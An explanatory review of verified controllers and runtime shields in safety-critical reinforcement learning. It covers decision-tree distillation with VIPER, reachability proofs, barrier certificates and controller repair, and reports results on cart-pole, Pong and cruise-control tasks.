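# Verified controllers and shields in safety-critical reinforcement learning: what the guarantees have delivered

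## What is a verified guarantee, and why simplify a controller to get one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Researchers have used it to train systems that play Go, race drones and steer robots. The learned behaviour is usually stored in a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers whether the system will ever do something dangerous. Verified controllers and shields address this problem with mathematical proof, where ordinary practice uses testing. Both need at least one component simple enough to prove things about.

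### One control task

A common small example is the inverted pendulum, a rod hinged at its base that topples unless a motor keeps correcting it. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) describes the pendulum by its state, which consists of the rod's angle from the vertical and the speed at which that angle is changing. At each tick of a clock, a rule called the policy, or controller, maps the state to an action, which here is the strength and direction of the motor's push. The learner then receives a reward, such as one point if the rod is still up, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

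A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. It is called "Markov" because the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The pendulum is an easy case because its motion is not random. Its new state is the old one plus its rate of change multiplied by the length of the tick.

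Zhu and colleagues let the rod start anywhere within 20 degrees of upright, with a similarly limited speed, and count it as fallen if it tilts more than 90 degrees from upright. Will a given controller ever let it fall?

### Why a high score is not a proof

Training alone cannot guarantee safety. A learner has to try actions to learn their consequences, and some of those actions will be bad. Designers can penalize unsafe actions, but as *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains, even a fully trained agent may choose one.

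Testing the finished controller helps less than one might expect, because tests usually measure an average score. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six high-scoring controllers for cart-pole, a relative of the pendulum in which a cart slides left and right to balance a pole. The reward matches the safety requirement exactly, with a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. All six controllers scored close to the maximum, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one it could prove safety for no more than 27.

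A failed proof is weaker evidence against a controller than an actual failure, so König and colleagues also searched for failures and found them for two of the six controllers. One of these failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs has about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. That record is excellent for a toy, but less reassuring for a controller that will run in thousands of machines for years, or one that may meet the bad starting states more often in service than in testing.

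### The form of every guarantee

A verified guarantee replaces the average with a claim about every case. It always has the same conditional shape: if the environment model is right, and the system starts in one of the covered states, then the specification holds over the stated horizon. The environment model is the mathematical description of how the world responds to actions. The specification is the formal statement of what the system must or must not do, and the horizon is the number of steps or the length of time that the claim covers. In symbols, write f for the environment model, π for the policy, S₀ for the covered starting states and n for the horizon. A simple safety guarantee then reads:

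for every s₀ in S₀ and every t ≤ n, the state sₜ is safe, where sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)).

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The output is yes or no, and a "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a concrete run in which the property fails. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that the statement includes the environment to make assumptions about it explicit.

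The value of a guarantee depends on those assumptions. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) proved that a cart-pole controller keeps its pole up for ten steps, from starting values within 0.05 of zero, under a linear approximation of the physics. König and colleagues later trained three controllers by the same method and confirmed that they were safe for ten steps, but two of them failed before step 200. These failures do not contradict the ten-step guarantees, which do not cover later steps.

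The environment model can be harder to supply than the proof. Equations of motion describe a pendulum well, but Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour traffic. An engineer can allow for the unknowns by letting the modelled traffic do almost anything, but the verifier will then report many collisions that could never happen.

### What a specification can require

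Most guarantees in this field concern safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, such as a drone colliding with a building. Any violation of a safety property can be observed in finite time, as when the drone hits a wall. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is also a safety property, although it sounds like a goal, because an observer can tell after 30 minutes whether the drone has met it.

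Without the deadline, the requirement becomes a liveness property, which says that something good must eventually happen. If the drone only has to arrive at some point, no finite recording can show a violation, because the drone might still arrive later. This makes liveness hard to enforce from outside. A supervisor can stop the drone from draining its battery too far from the destination, but it is hard to say when slow progress alone justifies taking over.

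In control theory, a controller is stable if the system settles towards its goal from every state in some region around it, as when a nudged pole returns to upright and comes to rest. Bastani and colleagues had a cart-pole controller that earned a perfect score but was not stable. The reward depended only on whether the pole stayed above a certain height, so the pole could wobble forever without lowering the score.

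Robustness here means that small changes in the input leave the action unchanged. If a controller moves a paddle left when it reads the ball's position as 10, it should do the same at 10.1. Checking this doesn't require a model of the environment, but the result covers only a single decision and doesn't show what happens over a series of them.

### Three tools for proving things

A constraint solver is a program that takes a set of formulas with unknown values and either finds values that satisfy them all or establishes that none exist. To prove a controller safe, researchers use the solver to search for a counterexample, which is a covered starting state from which the system, following the model, breaks the specification. The controller is proved safe if the solver establishes that no counterexample exists. Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 to check a small controller for a simplified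 version of the video game Pong. The controller had played perfectly in 50 test games, but Z3 found that the paddle can oscillate and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen.

Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states instead of single runs. It begins with the set of all starting states, computes a set that contains every state the system could occupy one step later, and repeats this up to the horizon. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the controller is safe for that many steps. The exact sets soon become complicated, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. Because these enclosures are slightly too large, a verdict of "safe" is still a proof, but a verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm. False alarms can be rare. In a second task, where a car must rock its way out of a valley, König and colleagues found a real failing run in 98.6%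 of the starting regions that their verifier could not prove safe.

An inductive invariant gets rid of the horizon. It is a set of states that meets three conditions:

- Safe: it contains no unsafe state.
- Initial: it contains every starting state.
- Inductive: from any state in the set, one step of the controlled system leads to another state in the set.

A run that begins inside an invariant never leaves it, because every step from a state inside leads to another state inside. For the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues looked for a formula E over the angle and speed that is positive on every unsafe state, is zero or negative on every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next. The states where E is zero or negative then form the invariant. This region is much smaller than the set of states in which the rod is still up. It has to leave some of those states out, because a rod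 that is nearly upright but swinging fast may already be impossible to keep from falling.

### Why large networks resist proof

Many networks consist of units that pass a positive input through and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit therefore acts as a switch, and the network computes a different linear formula for each pattern of switch settings. If a pendulum controller has 50 units, a solver that analyzes 20 steps at once has to handle 20 copies of the network. That makes 1,000 switches and, in the worst case, 2^1000 patterns.

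The alternative is to bound the network's output at each step without tracking every pattern. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that proceeding in short stages is often more tractable than solving one large query, but the errors carry forward. The slack in one step's enclosure enlarges the starting set for the next. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Vancomycert* that tools of this kind cannot provide guarantees over an unlimited horizon.

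Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability the "central obstacle". They ran six tools on twelve standard problems with 2 to 12 state variables, 10 to 50 steps and networks of roughly 500 units at most. Their own tool did best, certifying six of the eight problems in which the specification holds. None of the tools could solve the quadrotor or docking spacecraft problems. Controllers in current robots are far larger. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) describes direct verification of motion planners with millions of units as intractable. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, note that many tools accept only fairly shallow networks of a simple type, whereas robotics now uses transformers and diffusion models.

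A decision tree avoids much of this. It chooses an action through a series of threshold tests, such as "is the angle above 3 degrees?", and each path through the tests defines a box of states that all get the same action. When reachability analysis also works with boxes, the thresholds split them exactly into smaller boxes, so the controller adds no error. A linear formula is even easier to verify. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum controller multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the speed by −5.87 and adds the results. Substituting this formula into polynomial equations of motion gives polynomial inequalities, which existing solvers handle well.

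Bastani and colleagues measured the difference in verification time for robustness. For each of five states, checking a 769-node tree for the Atari game Pong took under three seconds. A network verifier of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and gave no answer for the fifth within an hour. These figures illustrate the gap but are a poor guide to its size today, because network verifiers have improved since 2018 and the test covered only a one-step property.

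Simplifying the controller also doesn't make the physics easier to verify. In the problems that Akinwande and colleagues studied, most of the harmful approximation error came from the equations of motion rather than the networks, which were small. König and colleagues used trees throughout, and their cart-pole proofs still ran out of memory before step 200. Simplification isn't always necessary, either. Sirman and colleagues kept a small network for antibiotic dosing and found a condition on single doses that a network verifier could check directly and that implies safety over any number of doses.

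### Replacing the network or guarding it

One strategy is to replace the network with a simpler controller, such as a decision tree or a short program. Engineers often train it to imitate a network that already performs well, a process called distillation. They then verify the simpler controller and deploy it alone, so the proof applies to the controller that actually runs. However, the simpler controller may not be able to do everything the network can. Zhu and colleagues point to experiments in which a linear controller could make a robot stand up but could not learn to make it walk efficiently.

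The other strategy keeps the network and adds a shield, a component that checks whether each proposed action is safe and blocks or replaces those that fail. Zhu and colleagues use a shield because a proof about the simple program does not carry over to the network it imitates, which may behave differently in some states. Their shield uses the environment model to predict the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside the program's inductive invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which the invariant ensures is safe.

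They tested the shield on a pendulum with its limits tightened from 90 degrees to 30, over 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. The pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times without the shield and never with it. The shield overrode 414 of five million decisions. The 41 failures occurred partly because the network had been trained for the looser limits. The proof already implies zero failures with the shield when the simulator and the environment model agree, so that result gives little information about a physical pendulum. The low override rate is more informative because it shows that the shield left almost all decisions to the network.

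A shield needs no access to the network's internals, so the proof does not depend on the network's size. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) acknowledges that a shield does need at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. The shield must also stay in place and keep working for as long as the system runs.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions in the current state, and the agent picks one. A post-shield lets the agent's safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a post-shield from a pre-shield by selecting one action from the list, preferably the agent's own choice if it appears there.

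With the same model and specification, pre-shielding and post-shielding can enforce the same safety property, so the choice depends mostly on how each affects learning. Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of some widely used algorithms can. Post-shielding fits almost any algorithm, but when the shield replaces the agent's proposed action, the agent may credit the resulting reward to the wrong action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the action that the shield carried out. In the comparison by *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), pre-shielded agents performed better than post-shielded ones.

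## What has been proved about decision-tree controllers?

Replacing a network with a decision tree involves two separate tasks: producing a tree that controls the system well, and proving that it is safe. Bastani and colleagues addressed both in 2018. Their training algorithm, VIPER, is still a common way to produce tree controllers, and the guarantees they proved vary widely in scope.

### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

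Decision trees are hard to train by ordinary reinforcement learning. Most training methods make small changes to a controller's parameters and measure the effect on its score, but a tree switches abruptly from one action to another at each threshold, so a small change often has no effect. VIPER therefore trains a tree to imitate a network that already performs well.

The obvious approach is to record the network at work and fit a tree to the recording. This tends to fail because the tree makes small mistakes, which lead it into states that the network never visited. An older method called DAgger deals with this by letting the student drive while the teacher says what it would have done. VIPER follows the same plan in repeated rounds:

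1. Run the current tree on the task several times and record every state it visits. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network drives.
2. Label each recorded state with the action that the network would take there.
3. Add these labelled states to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, picking a state more often if a mistake there would be costly.
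5. Fit a new tree to that training set with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in cross-validation. For Atari Pong, it used 80 rounds of 10 runs each.

The fourth step is VIPER's own addition. It draws each state s with a probability proportional to this weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the system takes action a in state s and the network then takes over. V(s) is the expected total reward if the network chooses every action from s onward. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst available action. Suppose the two possible pushes in a cart-pole task have values of 200 and 199 when the pole is upright and still, and 150 and 5 when it is about to fall. The weights are 1 and 145, so VIPER draws the second state 145 times as often.

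Bastani and colleagues use a made-up corridor to show why counting how often student and teacher agree isn't enough. A side exit near the left end leads to a large prize, and the right end holds a slightly smaller one. The teacher walks left and turns off at the exit. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the exit but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but earns almost as much as the teacher.

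The weighting also keeps trees small. VIPER needed 769 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, whereas DAgger without the weights needed 7,967.

VIPER's theorem limits how far the student's total reward can fall below the teacher's. If a run lasts T steps and ε is the average weighted error in training, the shortfall is at most about Tε plus a small term. The theorem does not cover VIPER's decision trees, because it assumes a convex loss function (roughly, one with a single valley) and the loss for decision trees is not convex. It also addresses only reward. Nothing in the training procedure makes a tree safe, so each tree still needs its own verification.

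The weights can be less informative when a network produces only a probability for each action and no estimate of future reward. VIPER then uses the logarithm of that probability in place of Q, so the weight measures how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another. The teachers for cart-pole and the simplified Pong game were networks of this kind.

*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a more basic limitation of imitation. If the teacher's strategy is too complex for a small tree, the tree may use its few tests to copy decisions that it doesn't need for a high reward. *SPOT* instead searches directly for the best tree of a given size. Each round of the search is guaranteed to find the optimal tree for that round's problem, but this guarantee is again about reward.

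### The proofs of 2018

The broadest of the VIPER proofs concerns a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The claim is that a 31-node tree never loses, however long the game lasts. Bastani and colleagues set out to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then applies again, so a proof about 40 steps covers a game of any length. The argument requires a minimum vertical speed, since a ball moving almost sideways could take arbitrarily long to come down.

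The solver Z3 first found the counterexample near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in that case, so copying it into a tree introduced this fault. Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had failed. The other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9 without changing the tree. Z3 proved both repaired versions correct, each in just under five seconds. Lengthening the paddle works as a repair because the proof covers the controller and its environment together, and a designer may be able to change either.

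The ten-step cart-pole proof is much narrower. The tree has three nodes, one for a test and two for the possible actions. The aim was to prove that the pole never falls, but the unlimited time horizon and nonlinear physics made this hard for the solver, so the proof covers only ten steps and uses a linear approximation. Z3 completed it in 1.5 seconds. In the usual version of cart-pole, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so ten steps cover a fifth of a second.

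Neither the network nor the tree copied from it brought the pole to rest, so a stable tree required a different teacher. The new teacher was a classical controller computed from the equations of motion and guaranteed to be stable near the upright position. Like the earlier tree, the resulting tree has three nodes, but each leaf holds a linear formula instead of a fixed action.

To prove this tree stable, Bastani and colleagues found a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else in the region, and always falling as the system moves. The search took 3.9 seconds and used a polynomial approximation of the physics. The proof covers every state in which all four state variables are within 0.03 of zero. It uses only the formula in the leaf that contains the upright position, so it is in effect a proof about a linear controller, for which control theory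 already had methods.

No equations of motion were available for Atari Pong, so robustness was the only property to check. This is simple to calculate for a tree. Each leaf covers a box of states, and the distance from the current state to the nearest box with a different action is the largest change in state that leaves the tree's action the same. For five random states, this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8.

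These robustness checks were much faster than those of Reluplex, the network verifier in the earlier comparison, but the times are for two unrelated controllers for the same game. Because the tree's teacher reads raw images, Bastani and colleagues ran Reluplex on a separate network instead, which they trained on the same seven numbers that the tree uses.

The largest VIPER tree came with no proof. It has 9,757 nodes and controls the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, scoring 4,014 against its teacher network's 4,189. That is good evidence that a tree can nearly match a network on a harder task. The 2018 work leaves open whether anyone could verify a tree of that size on such a robot.

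All of these proofs apply to the tree, not to the network it imitates. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to convert a network into a tree that chooses the same action in every state, so engineers can verify the tree and deploy the network. Each test in this tree compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold, so the states that reach a leaf no longer form a box. Verification became up to 21 times faster for a controller in the mountain-car task, where a car rocks its way out of a valley, but only twice as fast for cart-pole.

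### Cart-pole after step ten

König and colleagues extended the cart-pole horizon from 10 steps to 200. They trained 21 new trees with VIPER's method, and others with SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate a network. They did not re-examine the 2018 tree, so their findings are about what these methods tend to produce.

The six high-scoring controllers described earlier, three from each method, all passed the ten-step check. The two with known failures were both VIPER-type trees, one with three levels and the other with ten. The ten-level tree failed only from very rare starting states. The short horizon was a specification error, because ten steps cover only a fifth of a second and the pole is meant to stay balanced for longer.

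Of all 21 VIPER-type trees, 20 failed in at least one simulated run before step 200. This is less serious than it sounds, because ordinary testing would have raised doubts about many of them. Only three trees averaged at least 490 points out of 500 in a short test. Those three are the main concern, because their scores gave little reason to look further.

The verifier used for these results performs reachability analysis, splitting boxes of states along the tree's thresholds. It rounds every bound outwards so that rounding errors in its own arithmetic cannot invalidate a proof.

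The number of boxes can keep growing, because the verifier splits a box in two when it straddles a threshold, and each new box may straddle another threshold one step later. The verifier discards any box that lies inside another with the same action, but it still tends to run out of memory on cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often.

### Training on the verifier's counterexamples

A failed proof leaves the engineer with an unsafe or unproved tree and no guidance on how to improve it. VESPA, the method König and colleagues built around their verifier, uses the failure to choose where training should start. Starting from the box that reached an unsafe state would be useless, because the pole has already fallen by then. VESPA therefore uses the recorded actions to trace the box back ten steps, to a region where a better choice might still help.

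The tree then trains further. Half of its practice runs start in these traced-back regions and half in the normal way, so that it can still handle ordinary cases. The verifier checks the new tree and keeps it if the proof reaches at least as far as before. The cycle then repeats.

On cart-pole, 48 such runs raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. The final figure is a lower bound because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the runs. No tree was proved safe for the full 200 steps. The starting average doesn't represent all the trees, because König and colleagues left out those whose first check ran out of memory before finding a violation.

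The longer proofs came with a drop in the average score from 496 to 423 out of 500. The median was still 492, which suggests that a minority of trees got much worse. König and colleagues think the likely reason is that practice runs ended at step 200, while the score counts 500 steps. If so, the trees improved over the steps that the verifier examined and got worse after them.

Results were much better for mountain-car, where the car must reach the top of the hill within 200 steps. None of the initial trees achieved this from every starting position, and on average the verifier could prove success from 55.7% of the starting region. After at most five rounds of further training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof for the entire starting region, and the average score rose from 84 to 92. The 60 runs came from only six distinct initial controllers, so they are not 60 independent tests.

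Much of this gain comes from further training and checking rather than from the counterexamples. König and colleagues ran the same cycle with ordinary starting states only, still using the verifier to accept or reject each new tree. That version produced full mountain-car proofs in 46 of 60 runs and raised the cart-pole average to at least 85.2 steps. The counterexamples mainly made progress faster. On cart-pole, VESPA reached in two rounds what the version without them reached in ten.

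### Between the steps and beyond the last one

The proofs so far treat time as a series of discrete steps, but a real drone could leave its safe corridor and return between two steps. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents the first verifier for tree controllers that can rule this out. The tree still chooses an action only once per step. The verifier encloses the entire motion between steps in a polynomial with an error margin. At the next step, it passes the resulting set of states down the tree, splitting the set wherever it crosses a threshold.

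Their largest example is a 177-node tree that flies a simulated quadrotor with six state variables along a corridor for 30 control periods. The verifier handled all starting states together and took at most 6.5 minutes. An earlier proof for the network that the tree imitates required splitting the starting states into 16 groups, each taking between 10 and 59 minutes. The two proofs used different tools and computers, so the comparison is rough.

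The cart-pole result is more surprising, because it has no time limit. The verifier watches for the moment when the sets stop growing, meaning that every state at the start of a new control period already lies in a set it has examined. From then on nothing new can happen, and the proof holds forever. For cart-pole this occurred within 25 control periods. The tree is small enough to state in full, as Schilling and colleagues do in their conference slides:

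- If the pole's angle is at most −0.014, push left.
- Otherwise, if the angle is changing at a rate of at most −0.201, push left.
- Otherwise, push right.

This tree could be proved safe forever, while much larger trees could not be proved safe for 200 steps, partly because the requirements differ. Schilling and colleagues proved that the angle never exceeds 0.06, which is about 3.4 degrees if the figure is in radians, as in the equations of motion. König and colleagues also count a run as failed if the cart leaves its track. The five-node tree does not use the cart's position, so it cannot respond if the cart drifts. The tree also has only two thresholds, so the verifier has few occasions to split a set that crosses one. Schilling and colleagues found that the number of such crossings affects difficulty more than the number of nodes does.

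The method has limits even on small systems. A preliminary attempt to verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down failed. Schilling and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every tree controller, whether the system reaches its goal safely when there is no time limit. This is true even if each action moves the state at a fixed speed in a fixed direction, because such a system can simulate any computer program. Proofs about particular trees are still possible, and the successful cart-pole proof is one, but any verifier for this problem will sometimes fail to give an answer.

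Over a limited number of steps, an algorithm can always settle the question in these simple systems, but the computation can be enormous. A tree with m leaves can split every set of states into m pieces at each step, which leaves up to mᵏ sets after k steps. This growth exhausted the memory in the 200-step cart-pole checks.

### Many trees at once

A single small tree may be too crude for some tasks. A tree ensemble adds up the scores that many trees give to each action and picks the action with the highest total. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, verify the safety of such controllers over runs of any length.

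The method groups states by their answers to a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a truck carries more than two packages. This reduces a huge or infinite set of states to a finite number of groups. For each pair of groups, a solver checks whether the controller could move the system in one step from some state in the first to some state in the second. If no sequence of these moves leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the controller is safe for any number of steps. If there is such a sequence, it may exist only because the grouping is too coarse, so the method adds questions and tries again until it finds either a proof or a real failure.

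Jain and colleagues used Veritas, a tool made for tree ensembles, which was at least ten times faster than general-purpose solvers on all but the smallest problems. Veritas only accepts conditions that describe boxes, so they expressed other conditions as extra trees that impose a large penalty on any state that violates those conditions.

The ensembles performed about as well as the networks they imitated and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. One test problem was a logistics task based on an Airbus application, in which parts arrive by transport plane and the controller must never fill every storage rack. Another was to check whether a small wheeled robot would ever drive into a wall a given number of steps ahead.

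In these results, a controller counts as safe if it never enters an unsafe state on its way to the goal, even if it circles forever without getting there. The proofs establish this safety property but not the liveness property that the parts eventually reach the factory, which is left to ordinary testing.

### Repairing a controller without retraining it

VESPA's cart-pole trees show that retraining can change a controller's behaviour far from where it failed. The extra node in the 2018 Pong tree was a more precise repair, but people had to find it by studying the counterexample. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) automates that kind of repair with a procedure called ReachECO.

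Their controllers are small networks rather than trees. The networks take coarsely rounded inputs and compile into logic circuits. The rounding divides the states into box-shaped cells with one fixed action per cell, as the leaves of a simple tree do, and the repair procedure depends only on that structure.

When reachability analysis finds a possible violation, ReachECO looks for a different action in the cell just before it. If no action there helps, as when a car is already going too fast to brake in time, the procedure moves one step further back and searches again, now requiring a safe continuation that is one step longer. It must also reconcile the repairs, because two violations may require different actions in the same cell. Finally, it verifies the patched controller, which is unchanged outside the repaired cells.

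In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers and certified them as safe for unlimited time. The guarantee covered about 96% of the starting states from which a collision was still avoidable. Average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining could also produce certified controllers, but it changed the action in about 97% of cells, compared with 8% for ReachECO, when both methods were given in advance the states that make a collision unavoidable. The guarantee assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, a large assumption for a real road.

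The second task, docking a spacecraft, required the analysis to follow more than 850 steps. ReachECO certified all three controllers all the way to docking. The one with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In the third task, a car had to drive around two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 simulated runs without a collision, but the verifier reported a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed verification. Some of the changed cells lie in regions that the simulated runs almost never entered. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller was dangerous there or whether the verifier's enclosures were too loose. The distinction doesn't matter for certification, as long as changing the cells does no harm elsewhere.

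The search requires a lot of computation when the effects of a mistake appear only many steps later. In the cruise-control task, ReachECO could handle the largest set of starting states only when it was given the states that made a collision unavoidable, or when the search was limited to full braking as the only alternative action. Kresse and colleagues call systems with more state variables the most important remaining challenge.

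## What has been proved about controllers written as programs?

A decision tree usually has one fixed action per leaf, which is awkward when the action is a quantity such as a motor's force. A program can instead compute the action with a formula and switch between formulas when one isn't enough. Researchers who prove such programs safe mostly use them as the backup inside a shield. The program then only has to be safe, since good performance can come from the network.

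### Finding a rule and its proof

Zhu and colleagues' pendulum controller is a program with a single line:

action = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity

If the rod leans right and is moving right, both terms are negative and the motor pushes left. A search finds the two coefficients. It starts with both at zero, creates two versions by shifting them slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, and runs the simulated pendulum with each. As in VIPER, the program controls the pendulum while the network supplies the action it would have taken. The search scores each version by how closely its actions match the network's, subtracts a large penalty for any unsafe state, and moves the coefficients towards the better version.

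The penalty makes a safe rule likely but proves nothing. For the proof, Zhu and colleagues write S₀ for the starting states, where the angle is within 20 degrees and the angular velocity within 20 degrees per second of zero, and Sᵤ for the unsafe states, where either figure reaches 90. The formula E described earlier is called a barrier certificate, because it separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. In symbols, its three conditions are:

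1. E(s) > 0 for every state s in Sᵤ.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every state s in S₀.
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one step.

Every run starts with E at or below zero, and E never rises, so the states with E ≤ 0 form an inductive invariant and the proof covers runs of any length.

To find E, the user chooses a maximum degree, usually four. E is then a sum of all products of angle and velocity up to that degree, such as angle³ × velocity, each with an unknown coefficient. A solver looks for coefficients that satisfy all three conditions. If it finds none, the program may still be safe, because a polynomial of higher degree might have worked.

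The proof relies on an approximate model. Zhu and colleagues replace the pendulum's equations of motion with polynomials and divide time into short steps, assuming a constant rate of change within each. They acknowledge that this second approximation can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems. Their model can also include disturbances, which are unknown amounts of limited size added to the rate of change. In a lane-keeping task, for example, the disturbance is the curvature of the road. They estimate the limits by fitting a normal distribution to data. A normal distribution has no largest value, so the limit is a statistical judgement, and the proof does not cover disturbances that exceed it.

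### When one rule is not enough

Sometimes no single linear rule has a proof that covers every starting state. Zhu and colleagues then build a program from several rules in a loop:

1. Pick a starting state that no proof covers yet.
2. Search for a rule that imitates the network, and look for a barrier certificate that covers all the starting states.
3. If there is none, halve the size of the region around the chosen state and try again with only that region.
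4. Once a proof succeeds, save the rule with its invariant. Return to the first step unless the saved invariants already cover every starting state.

They call each newly chosen state a counterexample, but they mean only that the state has no proof yet, not that the system fails from it.

One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Its state is a position x and a velocity y. The first rule, 0.39x − 1.41y, had an invariant that left out the starting state x = 2.249, y = 2. The loop used that state to find a second rule, 0.88x − 2.34y, and the two invariants together covered every starting state. The finished program uses the first rule inside the first invariant and the second rule in the rest of the second invariant. Each rule keeps the system inside its own invariant, so the system never leaves the region the two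 invariants cover.

The loop can run forever, because the region in the third step can keep shrinking, but it finished on all 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues tried. A pendulum that may tilt no more than 23 degrees needed three rules, which took about 18 minutes to find.

Training a neural network first can make it easier to find a short program that works. Zhu and colleagues tried to train a linear rule directly for a pendulum with a weak motor, but neither reinforcement learning nor random search found one that worked, despite many attempts at tuning. Imitating a trained network, which nobody could verify, quickly produced a suitable rule.

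### What guarding the network costs

The finished program and its invariant become the shield described earlier. Zhu and colleagues tested shields on all 15 systems, with 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven of the simpler systems the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the networks failed 805 times without a shield and never with one.

| System | State variables | Failures without shield | Shield interventions | Extra running time |
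|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.4% |
| Pendulum (23-degree limit) | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.7% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 36 | 64 | 8.7% |
| Four-car platoon | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3.2% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

The shields rarely intervened. Even for the oscillator, the shield replaced fewer than 2% of the network's five million decisions, and 74% of those interventions prevented an unsafe decision. In the eight-car platoon, the network often repeated its unsafe choice right after a correction, so the shield intervened several times before the cars reached a state that the network could handle.

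The shielded network reached a steady state faster than the verified program alone on all 15 systems. For cart-pole, it took 681 steps on average, compared with 1,913 for the program.

Raising the degree of the polynomial reduced interventions but increased running time. Going from degree four to eight reduced interventions for the pendulum by 24% and increased the extra running time by about one percentage point. For the self-driving car, the same change reduced interventions by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%. Degree two was too simple for either system, and the solver found no certificate within two hours.

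Building a new shield can also be faster than training a new network. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart's pole by 15 centimetres and built a new shield in four minutes, whereas training networks of that size took at least 25 minutes. With the longer pole, the old network failed three times in 1,000 runs, and the new shield prevented all three failures with eight interventions. This only helps if the engineer knows the pole has changed, because the new proof depends on its length.

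### Faster shields with narrower proofs

Evaluating a long polynomial at every step takes time and memory. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replace the polynomial with a simpler test. Their tool, Aegis, computes an action from a safe linear rule and overrides the network's action if the two differ by more than a threshold. For a quadcopter, the rule is −0.48 × angle − 1.29 × angular velocity, and the threshold is 0.59.

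In tests on eight systems, reported in 2025, these shields intervened 313 times on average, compared with 473 for the polynomial ones. They added 1.28 seconds of running time, compared with 2.76, and used about a quarter of the memory. Neither kind of shield allowed a safety violation in 1,000 runs per system, while the unshielded networks averaged 79 violations.

Zero violations is a weaker result for Aegis, because its proof covers only the linear rule. Shi and colleagues use a linear model, inferred from samples of the system's inputs and outputs, to verify that the rule keeps the system safe from every starting state if the rule is always in control. They choose the threshold by counting violations in simulations. They do not prove that the network, acting within the threshold, will keep the system in states from which the rule can still keep it safe.

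When Shi and colleagues replaced the tuned thresholds with random ones, there were an average of 117 violations per 1,000 runs, more than with no shield. The tuned shields also removed much of the networks' advantage in settling quickly. On their own, the networks took an average of 13.3 steps to reach a steady state. With a shield they took 23.6, close to the 25.1 steps that the shields' own rules took.

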